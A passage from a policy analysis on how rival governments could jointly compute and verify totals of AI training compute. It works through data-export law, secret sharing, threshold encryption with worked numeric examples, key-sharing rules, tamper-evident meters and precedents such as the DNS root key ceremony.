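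US export regulations take nearly the opposite approach. Sending unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end to a set standard and doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, including China. Giving a foreigner the key can count as an export. So US laws differ on whether ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message, is legally the same as the message.

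### Military and government sites

A data center may run ordinary commercial work next to work for an army or intelligence service. The hours of computing could then be secret even if the developer's name and the type of chip are not. The National People's Congress leaves data involving state secrets to China's secrecy law and has the Central Military Commission write separate rules for military data. Encrypting the figure properly wouldn't excuse a company that broke those rules, because the state decides who may handle the secret and in what form.

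Compute figures that aren't secret separately can become secret when added up. For example, the total computing hours from every site a defense contractor uses could show the size of a weapons project, even if one site's hours would be harmless to disclose. China's revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, requires government bodies to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information likewise allowed American officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they revealed something new and sensitive.

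Governments will probably insist on leaving secret sites out, as the Euratom treaty does with nuclear material meant for defense. If, for example, 3 of the 4 American units came from a classified site and the United States omitted them, the total would fall from 12 to 9, under the limit of 10. A less damaging exemption would let the government include the hours in its national figure without saying which site they came from. Other governments would have to trust that figure, since their inspectors couldn't visit the site.

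### Whether a data share is still data

Secret sharing turns the Emirati 5 into 12, 39 and 54. Anyone who has only the 12 learns nothing about the Emirati site, but a law on exporting data might still apply to that number. The most developed answers come from European data-protection law, and they differ somewhat.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, considered "split or multi-party processing" in EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021). The recommendations are for companies that send personal data to countries whose laws don't protect it well enough, and they describe extra safeguards that can make such a transfer lawful. In the Board's example, a company splits its data and sends the pieces to independent processors in different countries. The processors calculate on the pieces, and the company puts the results together itself.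 The Board accepts this as an effective safeguard if all of the following hold:

- Nobody can interpret a piece or link it to a person without additional information.
- Each piece goes to a separate processor in a different country.
- Any joint calculation gives the processors no new information.
- The method is secure even against a participant who deliberately breaks its rules.
- The company has checked that the authorities in those countries couldn't identify anyone by combining a piece with what they already know.
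- There is no evidence that the authorities in those countries work together in a way that would let them rebuild the data and misuse it, and neither country's authorities have the power to reach all the pieces.

The simple addition in the three-country example does not meet the condition about rule-breaking. If Holder A announced 14 instead of the correct 18, the three sums would add to 108 and the total would appear to be 8, which is under the limit. Stronger methods let the others detect this, but they require more computation.

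The condition on collaboration is harder to satisfy, because governments would be holding the shares and deliberately cooperating. The Board is concerned about cooperation that lets them rebuild the original data, so a scheme in which each agency only adds its own column might pass. But the operator would have to judge whether the agencies could be secretly exchanging shares, and consider where the shares are stored. If all three agencies rented storage from American cloud companies, the US government might be able to demand 12, 39 and 54 and work out the Emirati figure, 5.

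The Board's example also returns the result to the company that supplied the data, whereas a compute scheme sends it to foreign governments, which is the kind of disclosure blocking laws target. Immuta's *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023), written about the Board's earlier draft, argues that split processing doesn't easily make it lawful for a recipient abroad to analyze the data.

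The EU Court of Justice considered a related question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, without having told the commenters that Deloitte might receive them. The EU's data-protection supervisor objected.

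The court held that coded data is personal data only for a holder with means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The agency had the list of codes, so the comments remained personal data in its hands even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. The agency's duty to inform commenters about who would receive their data also depended on whether the agency could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

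By analogy, a Norwegian agency with one share of an engineer's records might hold no personal data, while the operator that made the shares would still have all its duties toward the engineer. The agency's position would be weaker if it had a legal way to get the other shares. In *Breyer* (2016), the same court held that an internet address can be personal data for a website's owner if the owner has legal means of identifying the user with the internet provider's help. Governments have more such means than most website owners do.

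Estonia's data-protection regulator went further when the company Cybernetica wanted to link tax and education records to find out whether students who worked while studying were less likely to graduate on time. Cybernetica planned to split the records into shares, which three organizations would use for the calculation. The regulator took the view that the study needed no permit for processing personal data, because nobody running the calculation could identify anyone. The regulator's view is encouraging for a compute scheme, but all three organizations were in one country under one set of laws, and it gave that view before the GDPR took effect.

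The Estonian regulator treated the shares as outside the law, while under the court's reasoning, whether the law covers them depends on who holds them. The European Data Protection Board treats sending them as a transfer that splitting the data can make safe. None of the three had to consider a government collecting shares about another country's industry.

### From personal data to commercial and security data

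Some of this reasoning also applies to trade secrets. The law protects a trade secret because it is valuable and not generally known, and because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A share that reveals nothing doesn't disclose the developer's usage, and splitting the figure looks like a reasonable step to protect it. The operator, as the sender, still knows the original figure, so it has to respect the confidentiality clause in its contract with the developer whatever the recipients can see.

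This argument carries over much less well to security laws. Data-protection law applies when someone can identify a person from the data, so making that impossible can take the data outside the law. Article 36 of China's law instead depends on where the data is and who receives it. The National People's Congress defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, and makes no exception for records the recipient can't read. A lawyer could argue that one share isn't a record of any information, but no Chinese ruling on this point is known, so a cautious operator would ask for approval first.

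Aggregation also protects compute reports less well than student records. A statistic about thousands of students reveals little about any one of them, but someone who knows the other countries' figures can subtract them from a compute total to find the remaining one. A regulator could reasonably accept the student statistic as anonymous and still regard the compute total as a disclosure.

### Three ways to send less across the border

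Governments could arrange the calculation so that less of the original data leaves each country. To test the designs, suppose all three countries in the example have a law worded like China's Article 36.

In the first design, operators export shares. The Emirati operator sends 12 to an American agency and 39 to a Norwegian one, and an Emirati agency keeps 54. The order in which the operator chooses these numbers could matter legally. It can pick 12 and 39 at random before it opens its log, and only then calculate the 54 that makes the sum correct. The numbers sent abroad would have been the same if the site had supplied 3 units or none, so the operator has a good argument that it hasn't exported any data from the log. The Emirati agency later announces the sum of its column, 58, which depends partly on the Emirati figure, but the shares from the other two reports help to disguise that figure.

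The second design exports only ciphertext. Some encryption methods let a computer add numbers without decrypting them. The American and Emirati operators could send their encrypted figures to a computer in Norway, which would add all three and produce an encrypted total of 12. The governments would then use their key shares to decrypt only that total.

Sending an encrypted figure abroad is more exposed to legal objections than sending a secret share, because the ciphertext contains the whole figure and anyone who obtains the key can read it. Ciphertext might also become readable if someone finds a weakness in the encryption, whereas a share alone reveals nothing about the figure, however powerful computers become. The EDPB accepts encrypted storage abroad as a safeguard only if, among other conditions, the exporter or someone it trusts in a suitable country keeps control of the key.

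Whether a split key satisfies that condition depends on which governments must cooperate to decrypt. If all three must, nothing sent from the Emirates can be opened without Emirati consent. If any two are enough, the United States and Norway could together decrypt the Emirati figure of 5 as well as the total. An Emirati official could then reasonably say that exporting the ciphertext amounted to exporting the figure.

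The third design keeps the logs at home and exports one combined number from each country. Each pair of governments first agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose the United States and Norway agree on 30, Norway and the Emirates on 65, and the Emirates and the United States on 80. With arithmetic modulo 100 as before, they would announce the following:

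| Government | Own figure | Random numbers | What it announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | + 30 − 80 | 54 |
| Norway | 3 | − 30 + 65 | 38 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | − 65 + 80 | 20 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 112 → 12 |

The random numbers cancel, so the announcements add up to the right total. Someone who sees only the Emirati announcement of 20 can't tell what the real Emirati figure was. The United States and Norway could work it out by pooling what they know, but they could also get it by subtracting their own figures from the total.

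This design comes closest to exporting only the result, although something that depends on each country's figure always has to cross a border. It also lets each government remove duplicates, convert chip-hours into FLOP and check usernames under its own laws. If the members used shares instead, they might have to split whole logs to do the same work jointly. Announcing only whether the total exceeds 10 would take further rounds of encrypted messages, because plain addition reveals the total.

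| Design | What crosses the border before the result | Obstacle it removes or reduces | What may still need permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export shares | Random-looking numbers, perhaps for a whole log | No single foreign holder can read the figure | The shares, under a law that covers data in any form |
| Export ciphertext | The full figure in encrypted form | The figure is unreadable without enough key shares | The ciphertext, especially if foreign governments can open it together |
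| Keep inputs at home | One disguised number per country | The log stays in the country, so most localization rules no longer matter | The disguised number, under the strictest laws |

The third design seems the easiest to defend legally, mainly because an official can approve one defined number per quarter without approving the export of a log. However, foreign agencies could not detect a false figure because they would have nothing to compare it with. To check the figure, the members would need a right to inspect the log where it is kept, and that right would require an agreement.

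### A legal basis for the result

All three designs reveal the total of 12 to foreign governments. None removes the legal obstacle to this, because the United States can use the total to calculate the 5 that the Emirates wanted to protect, even though the Emirati log never leaves the country. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less and be easier to approve, but it would still give a foreign authority information from domestic records.

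Governments solved a similar problem with bank accounts. FATCA, a 2010 US law, required foreign banks to report American taxpayers' accounts to the US tax authority. Banks in many countries couldn't do so directly without breaking privacy or bank-secrecy laws. The US Treasury therefore negotiated agreements under which banks report to their own government, which forwards the data to the US.

The same route would suit compute. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals to hand over data without approval, but the Chinese authorities themselves may respond to foreign requests under treaties or the principle of reciprocity. Article 32 of the Data Act covers orders to cloud providers. If Norway collected the 3 units under its own law and entered them into the calculation, no foreign agency would give orders to a provider there. Each host state would act on its own territory, which also fits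 a register that assigns every site to one government.

Officials would still need legal authority to send the figures on. In the United States, for example, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. An American agency that received the 4 units in confidence might therefore need a statute to use them in a calculation with foreign governments. A domestic regulator may also try to stop transfers that governments have agreed to. Belgium's data-protection authority ordered an end to the FATCA transfers in 2023, though a court annulled the order that December. Leaving individuals' names out of compute reports would avoid that dispute.

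A treaty could settle most of the remaining questions in a few clauses. It would have to define the result, name the governments entitled to it and approve its release in advance, so that operators and officials don't need new permission every quarter. It should also bar members from using their courts or cloud companies to collect other members' shares. That would help with the European Data Protection Board's worry about collaboration, because the law under which the shares were sent would include a promise not to rebuild the data. DATUREX's *Recital 101*, a copy of the Data Act's explanatory text, says that foreign orders should be enforceable when they rest on an international agreement.

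China and the United States have at least discussed exchanging sensitive information about AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the October export proposal came while the two countries were making progress on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such notices are easier to agree on than regular reports on data centers, because a government sends one only after something has gone wrong.

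## Splitting the decryption key among governments that distrust each other

A treaty can authorize the release of one total per quarter, but anyone who holds the whole decryption key can read any message encrypted for it. If one government held the whole key, the others would have to trust it not to read their separate reports. They would have to trust an international agency in the same way, and a thief who broke into the agency's computers once could read everything. The governments can avoid this by creating the key together, so that none of them ever has all of it.

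### Creating the key and opening the total

The example below uses a variant of the encryption method that cryptographer Taher Elgamal published in 1985. The variant lets people add numbers while they are still encrypted. The three countries again report 4, 3 and 5 units, and all three must cooperate to decrypt. The multiplication is modulo 47, so everyone divides each result by 47 and keeps only the remainder.

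| | United States | Norway | UAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 3 | 7 | 9 | 19, which nobody calculates |
| Published number: 2^secret | 8 | 34 | 42 | 3 |
| Figure to report | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| One-time random number | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13, which nobody calculates |
| Report, first half: 2^random | 32 | 4 | 17 | 14 |
| Report, second half: 2^figure × 3^random | 34 | 25 | 16 | 17 |
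| Partial decryption: 14^secret | 18 | 24 | 4 | 36 |

The governments go through five steps:

1. Each government picks a secret number, raises 2 to that power and publishes the result. The product of the three published numbers, 3, is the public key.
2. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a report. The Emirati operator picks 6 at random and turns its figure of 5 into the pair 17 and 16.
3. Anyone can combine the reports by multiplying all the first halves and all the second halves. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the result, 14 and 17, is an encrypted version of the total.
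4. Each government raises 14 to the power of its own secret number and publishes the answer. These answers are the partial decryptions, and their product is 36.
5. The governments look for the number that gives 17 when multiplied by 36. It is 7, which is also 2^12 modulo 47, so the total is 12.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that existing computers can't.

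In the first step, the government that publishes last can choose the public key. Suppose the United States waits until Norway and the Emirates have published 34 and 42, and then publishes 37 instead of 8. The public key becomes 8. The United States knows that 8 is 2^3, so it can by itself decrypt every report. To prevent this, each government can first publish a sealed commitment to its number, and then prove that it knows the secret behind that number.

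Cryptographers call this kind of system threshold encryption. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that definitions of its security still varied, even though NIST, the US standards agency, was already working on standards. A treaty would therefore have to specify the exact protection it requires.

### Why the same governments could open one report

The secret numbers can decrypt a single report as well as the total. If the three governments raise 17, the first half of the Emirati report, to their secret powers instead of raising 14, they get the Emirati figure of 5. Each government therefore has to multiply the reports itself, check that the result is 14 and 17, and refuse to decrypt anything else. The Emirates can protect its own report this way only because decryption requires all three governments.

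The IACR, a professional association of cryptographers, used a similar system for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key. All three had to cooperate to decrypt the results, and together they could also have read individual votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, on Schneier on Security, quotes the association's explanation that no two trustees could read individual votes on their own.

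A government could program its machine to decrypt only one combined total per quarter, but it could also reprogram the machine in secret. The canceling random numbers from the previous section would add some protection. The Emirati operator would encrypt its disguised figure of 20 instead of the real 5, so anyone who opened the report would see only 20. The United States and Norway could still work out the 5 together. Also, if one country failed to report, the random numbers wouldn't cancel and the total would be meaningless.

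### Five states and four rules

The choice of access structure matters more in a larger group. Suppose the members are three allies, A1, A2 and A3, and two of their rivals, B and C. If any three of the five can decrypt, the allies can open every report from B and C without asking either of them.

Under a 4-of-5 rule, the allies can't decrypt the result alone, but any two states can block it by refusing to help decrypt it. Under a 5-of-5 rule, each state has a veto.

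A mixed rule could require two of the three allied A states and either B or C. Suppose the key is 7. The members split it into two random-looking parts, 40 and 68, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. They divide the 40 among the allies so that any two can recover it. If the random number used is 30, the allies' key shares are 70, 100 and 29 (40 plus one, two and three times 30, modulo 101). B and C each get a copy of the 68.

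A1 and A2 can recover the 40 by subtraction, as in the earlier example with three holders, and combining it with B's 68 gives them the key, 7. The three allies alone know only the 40, and B and C alone know only the 68. Neither number narrows down the key at all. In a real system, nobody would reconstruct the key itself.

The last column of this table shows how often enough states would be available to decrypt if each were unavailable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others:

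| Rule | Can the allies decrypt alone? | Who can block the result? | Lost shares it can survive | Result available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Yes | Any three states | Any two | 99% |
| 4-of-5 | No | Any two states | Any one | 92% |
| 5-of-5 | No | Any one state | None | 59% |
| Two of A1, A2, A3 and one of B, C | No | Two allies, or B and C together | Any one, and six of the ten possible pairs | 96% |

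Any four of the five states include at least two allies and one rival, so 4-of-5 already meets the mixed rule's requirements, but it needs one more state than the mixed rule does. The mixed rule therefore works more often but protects reports less well. Under the mixed rule, A1, A2 and B could open a report from C, whereas under 4-of-5 they would also need A3 or C itself. If C fears B as much as it fears the allies, it may prefer 4-of-5.

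The percentages are too optimistic for a political crisis, in which B and C might well refuse together. Only the 3-of-5 rule would then produce a result, but B and C are unlikely to accept it. For this group, the mixed rule seems the best compromise as long as B and C trust each other somewhat.

Splitting the key helps less if there is only one rival, because that state then has a veto. With just two members, such as the United States and China, no compromise is possible, because either one can act alone or both must agree (Simmons, 1991, *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*).

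### Where the mixed rule comes from

Gustavus Simmons worked on these problems at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The US military already required two people to act together to use a nuclear weapon, and Simmons wanted to extend the idea to actions controlled by a treaty. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) imagined a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree to an action. Even if every American agreed, none of them could take the place of a missing Russian. Simmons called such schemes "compartmented."

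Each country can decide separately how to organize its own team, according to Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. In a compute scheme, A1 could divide its share between a ministry and an independent regulator so that neither could use it alone. The other four states wouldn't have to change anything, or even know about the division.

The 1991 paper covers less symmetrical rules, such as one in which the United States keeps a veto over an action but two of its three allies must also agree. Simmons showed that a designer can build requirements like these separately and then combine them, provided that each involves different participants. The five-state example combines the 40 and the 68 in this way.

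Simmons credits Ito, Saito and Nishizeki with the first proof that secret sharing can implement any rule for which groups can decrypt, provided that adding a member to a group never takes that ability away. Their method splits the key separately for each group that should be able to decrypt. The mixed rule has six smallest groups of three states each, so the five states would hold a total of 18 pieces instead of five. If any 10 of 20 states could decrypt, there would be 184,756 groups. Simmons therefore considered the method more a proof that a solution exists than a practical way to build one.

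Diplomats couldn't use key shares to enforce a rule such as "any three states, unless B objects," because adding B to a group that can already decrypt doesn't stop the group from decrypting. B can have a veto only if nobody can decrypt without its share.

### Creating the shares without a trusted outsider

In the five-state example, whoever chooses the 7, splits it and hands out the pieces could keep a copy. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, observed that participants in commercial and international settings usually have nobody they all trust. They proposed starting with a key that can be used only with everyone's consent. Each participant contributes a secret random number, and the key is the sum. Each participant then decides who, if anyone, may stand in for it.

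To get the mixed rule this way, each ally would split its contribution between the other two allies, while B and C would exchange copies of theirs. A1 and A2 could then together replace a missing A3, and B could replace a missing C. The three allies would still lack the contributions from B and C. No state would have to trust an outsider, and each would choose its own substitutes.

This method doesn't stop a state from handing out false pieces. A1 and A2 might believe they could stand in for A3, then discover during a dispute that they couldn't. Ingemarsson and Simmons left this problem for a later paper. Cryptographers have since developed ways for holders to check that their pieces fit together. Shoup (2025) describes a simple scheme for groups of up to about 13 that create or renew shares only occasionally. That would be enough for five states that do so every quarter, but not for a treaty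 with a hundred members.

### When a state joins or leaves

Holders can replace their shares without changing the key. To renew the shares of the 40, the allies could add 12, 24 and 36 to their old shares, which gives 82, 23 and 65 modulo 101. A1 and A2 can still recover the 40 from 82 and 23. But a thief who stole A1's old share of 70 last year and A2's new share of 23 this year would get 16 instead of 40. In practice, each ally would contribute to the added numbers so that none knew the others' new shares.

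Renewal protects the members only if they delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have deleted a number. Suppose C leaves and keeps its copy of the 68. The remaining states could change the two parts to 50 and 58, which still add up to the key of 7. C's 68 would be useless with the new shares. But if A1 and A2 had kept their old shares, they could recover the old 40, combine it with C's 68 and get the same key, which decrypts new reports as well as old ones.

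The members therefore need a completely new key when a state leaves, but the new key protects only future reports. Anyone who copied an old encrypted report can still open it with enough shares of the old key.

Simmons dealt with an easier version of this problem in the paper on prepositioned schemes. Twelve officers at a missile battery hold shares in advance, but no two of them can launch a missile until a commander sends one more piece of information. To take that power back, both the extra piece and the code that the missile accepts have to change. This version is easier because a missile can be given a new code, which isn't possible for an encrypted report in a foreign archive.

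The best remedy is probably to create a new key every quarter, so that an old group of holders can open only one quarter's reports. The members could also keep the reports short and use the canceling random numbers. The reports should leave out engineers' usernames, because a former member might open them in ten years.

Even an honest new member can upset the balance. Suppose a fourth ally, A4, joins under the 4-of-5 rule, and the members give it a share without changing the threshold. The rule becomes 4-of-6, and the four allies can decrypt alone unless the members raise the threshold to five. Under the mixed rule, the members could give A4 a share of the 40 and leave everything else as it was.

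Ingemarsson and Simmons describe earlier work by Catherine Meadows in which a set number of existing members can together issue a share to a new one. But a share of an existing key would also let A4 help open reports from before it joined. Starting new members with the next quarter's key would be safer.

### When a state refuses halfway through

A state that stops cooperating can withhold its report or its partial decryption. If the UAE withheld its report, the total in the three-country example would be 7 instead of 12, and if it withheld its partial decryption, the other two governments would learn nothing.

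The Emirates could still learn the total without sharing it. If the United States and Norway publish their partial decryptions, 18 and 24, first, the Emirates can privately calculate its own, 4, and find that the total is 12. It can then refuse to publish the 4. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) explains why this can be a sensible strategy. If participants want the secret but would rather that others didn't get it, like heirs looking for buried treasure, each does better by withholding its share of the secret. If they take turns, the last one has nothing to gain by revealing its share.

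People sometimes also refuse because they think the action itself would do harm. Desmedt and Slinko give the example of the Soviet Union, where two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. The officials had to judge whether a launch was a good idea, rather than compete to learn a secret, and a refusal could be the best outcome for everyone.

Governments could have both kinds of reason to refuse to help decrypt a compute total. B might want to see the total for an American developer without letting C see it. The developer's own government might not want anyone to see it, especially if the developer was over the limit.

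One solution is to have a neutral agency collect the partial decryptions privately and publish them all at once. The agency would learn the total slightly before the members did, but it couldn't decrypt any individual report unless enough members helped. Spare keyholders would also help, because under the mixed rule B gains little by withholding its partial decryption if C is willing to take its place.

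The members would still need a default rule for a missing answer. Baker and colleagues note that states could take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. If a report were missing, the members could assume that the site had run at the full capacity listed in the register of sites, for the developer, all quarter. This would give host states a strong reason to report on time.

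The assumption might punish the wrong party. If the Emirates failed to report, the American developer would appear to be over the limit even if it had done nothing wrong. A rival government could exploit this to start an investigation into a foreign company. It would be fairer to penalize the state that refused, for example by cutting it off from other members' totals until it cooperated. Meanwhile, the developer could show its own records to clear its name.

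A key share might also go missing by accident. In the IACR election, one of the three trustees, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key, so the association had to void the election and rerun it under a rule that let any two of the three decrypt. heise online's *WTF* remarked that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Losing a share would be easier to recover from in a compute scheme than in an election, because the operators would still have their figures and could encrypt them again with a new key. But the other governments couldn't tell a lost share from a refusal, so a state could delay a result by claiming a loss whenever the answer looked embarrassing. The treaty might allow a few weeks to create a new key after the first loss and treat a second loss as a refusal.

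### What leaves the data center

Splitting the key protects a figure once it is encrypted, but it doesn't show that the figure is true. Suppose the United States and the Emirates agree to put a meter in the Emirati data center. The Emirates, as host, will worry that the meter sends out more than the agreed number of units. The United States, as monitor, will worry that someone in the building has changed the number. Nuclear inspectors have the same worry about equipment in a host's hands. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that a host has a strong incentive to cheat when inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is real.

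Simmons's work on this problem began with sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. The host could replace a sensor's readings if they were unencrypted, but if they were encrypted, it couldn't know what else was in them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution with two keys. The sensor encrypts each message with a key that the host doesn't have. The host gets a second key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can read each message before sending it on. The monitor also decrypts the message and checks that it contains prearranged information, such as a fixed string of digits, which shows it is genuine.

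If the same key both signed and checked messages, the host could not have it until after the message had gone out, because it could use the key to forge a message. Two keys also suit a treaty with many members, since all of them can check a message without being able to fake one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper, recommended using two keys for the test-ban stations. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, wanted to protect the commands sent to the stations in the same way.

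A later paper by Simmons, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, extended the idea to several parties that expect each other to cheat. Each party adds its own means of authentication to the same data and has to trust only its own part. Forging a message without detection would require all of them to collude. For compute, the American and Emirati governments could each attach a signing device to the same meter, and both devices would sign the 5.

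Sandia National Laboratories has built several of these protections into sensors. One sensor, described in its 2019 slides, signs its data at the source and numbers every message, so that missing or repeated messages are easy to spot. The sensor's case destroys the signing key if it detects tampering.

A signature can also carry hidden information. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side couldn't forge. This work led to the discovery that such signatures could hide a second message (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). The host country might read the visible message, find nothing wrong and still let a secret out, so governments would want to examine the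 signing method as well as the message.

Unlike a seismic reading, a compute report must not be readable on its own by the other governments. The test-ban design could probably be adapted to meet this requirement. The meter would show the Emirati host the figure of 5 and the random number 6. The host could repeat the encryption and confirm that it gives 17 and 16 before letting the signed report leave. The host would also want a say in choosing the random number, since someone could hide information there too.

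None of this proves that the meter measured correctly. The governments would have to inspect its design, its installation and the factory it came from. The machines that hold the key shares are less of a problem, because each government can build its own instead of trusting another's.

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how hard it can be to split a key in practice. They worked with an unnamed international organization whose member governments didn't necessarily trust each other. In 1999 it began a project to authenticate data from its environmental monitoring stations around the world, and it considered splitting its signing key among members. But there was no practical way to split a key for the signature method that several governments preferred, and researchers had found weaknesses in some of the alternatives, including one that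 let a dishonest participant influence how a key was created and learn the whole key.

The organization settled for an administrative rule that several authorized people had to approve each station's key before a central server would certify it. This is weaker than splitting the key, because whoever controls the server could presumably ignore the rule. By the time Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data successfully. But the staff found the procedures burdensome, and those who didn't understand the system tended to think it wasn't worth the trouble. The organization also hadn't fully worked out how to replace old keys. A compute scheme could use better cryptography today, but it would still need trained officials in every member state.

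### What the internet's root key can teach

The best-known working example of shared control over a key is the ceremony for the root key of the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root key lets computers check that these addresses are genuine. It signs a second key, which signs the data, as ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains. ICANN coordinates the internet's names and usually holds the ceremony four times a year.

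The root zone key is kept inside a special machine in a secure building. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers, called Crypto Officers, to take part when the key is used. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root data. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the machine. The officers also watch the procedure and report back to the internet community.

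Restoring certain backup material requires five people from a separate group of seven, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The higher threshold makes sense because restoration should rarely be needed. A compute scheme could likewise require more states to restore a lost key than to decrypt a routine total.

Much of the procedure would also suit governments. On August 12, 2026, the officers met in El Segundo, California, to sign the key for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old machines. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) has the agenda and a recording of the live broadcast. IANA reserves the next day in case something goes wrong, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers what to do if the officers are unavailable.

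Replacing the key is slow even among people who cooperate. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, ICANN had to retire a root key created in 2023 because the machines protecting it were no longer supported. It created another in 2024 and scheduled the changeover for October 2026. A compute scheme with a new key every quarter would have to replace keys much faster, though it would need to distribute each key only to its members and their operators, not to computers all over the world.

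The officers differ from states in more important ways. They are independent experts who all want the DNS to work, and none of them gains anything if a signature is late. ICANN can replace an officer who stops attending, but the members of a compute scheme can't replace China or the United States. The root key's machine also belongs to one organization, and the August ceremony took place in the United States. B and C would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement for a key that decrypts reports about their data centers.

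Misuse of a decryption key is also harder to detect than misuse of the root key. The root key signs public information, so a false signature has to appear in public before it can fool anyone, and experts can notice it. But if A1, A2 and B secretly decrypted C's report, the encrypted file would look exactly the same afterward.

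## Trials and designs for computing on governments' secret data

As far as is publicly known, no rival states have run a joint calculation on figures they keep secret from each other. Estonia ran one on real tax records, but all the participants were in Estonia. Statistical offices have tested similar methods across borders, but so far not on real secret data. Systems for governments that expect each other to cheat exist only as designs, which researchers have tested on invented data, if at all.

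| Project | Who takes part | What they put in | Who learns what | Real secret data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian student study | Two Estonian public bodies | Tax and education records | Researchers get statistics | Yes |
| UN PET Lab | Four national statistical offices | Trade figures | Analysts get answers to their queries | No, the figures were public |
| JOCONDE | European statistical offices and their partners | Population registers or phone-network data | Whoever the participants name in advance | No production system yet |
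| Satellite research | Two satellite operators | Orbits | Both get the risk of a collision | None known |
| ExTRUST | States that collect software flaws | Lists of flaws | Each state learns which of its own flaws another state also has | No |

### Real records inside one country

The Estonian study of working students went ahead in 2015, after the data-protection regulator had said it needed no permit. It linked about ten million tax records from the tax board with half a million records from the education ministry. Three organizations calculated on the shares: the state's Information System Authority, the finance ministry's IT center and Cybernetica, which had developed the software. The researchers saw only the statistics.

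The method guaranteed privacy only if no two of the three organizations colluded, and it relied on all three to run the agreed software. These assumptions were reasonable for organizations that answered to the same courts, but the United States, Norway and the Emirates have no court in common. If an agency secretly passed its shares to another country, only its own government could punish it, and that government might have ordered the transfer.

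### Tests between statistical offices

The United Nations launched its PET Lab in 2022 to test privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). The statistical offices of the United States, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands took part in the first trial, which used trade figures. These suit such a test because one country's exports are another's imports, and the two records often disagree. An analyst in one office could query data on another office's server and get an answer with random noise added.

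The trade figures were already public, so no office risked anything if the protection failed. The trial could test whether the offices could connect their systems, but not whether they would trust those systems with secrets. A compute scheme also couldn't use much noise, because a true total of 9.5 units might then be reported as 10.5, over the limit.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran JOCONDE (Joint On-demand COmputation with No Data Exchange) from April 2024 to March 2026, with Cybernetica as its contractor. The project was a step toward a permanent service, which Eurostat wanted so that statistical offices could reuse one system instead of building a new one for every study. According to Cybernetica, the project delivered a full specification and a small-scale prototype, and left the production system to future projects.

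In one of the prototype's test cases, two countries want to know how many people have registered as residents of both. Each supplies names, dates of birth, sex and countries of birth, and the only output is the number of matches. Eurostat's *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (2025) set a target of processing 100 million records in under 72 hours on commercially available hardware. For a harder version that would recognize "Köbler" and "Koebler" as the same name, Eurostat allowed the testers to use weaker security and estimate how long the secure version would take.

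Eurostat intended these cases for testing, not for producing official statistics. Cybernetica's account of the finished project gives no running times and mentions no real personal records. Cybernetica reported at the time that an earlier Eurostat project also left the use of real personal data to future pilots.

JOCONDE's procedure may be its most useful part for a compute scheme. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) describes a file that the participants sign before each calculation. The file lists who supplies data, what the calculation is, which machines run it, who gets the result and when everything is due. The machines enforce these terms. In the three-country example, the file would name the three governments, the quarter, the calculation (a sum) and the governments entitled to the answer of 12.

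A participant may also run one of the computing machines itself, which lets it halt a calculation. The Emirates would probably like that, though a key that needs all three governments would give them the same veto. Eurostat would operate the system and decide who could join. Rival governments would have to find or create an organization to do both.

### Designs for participants who expect cheating

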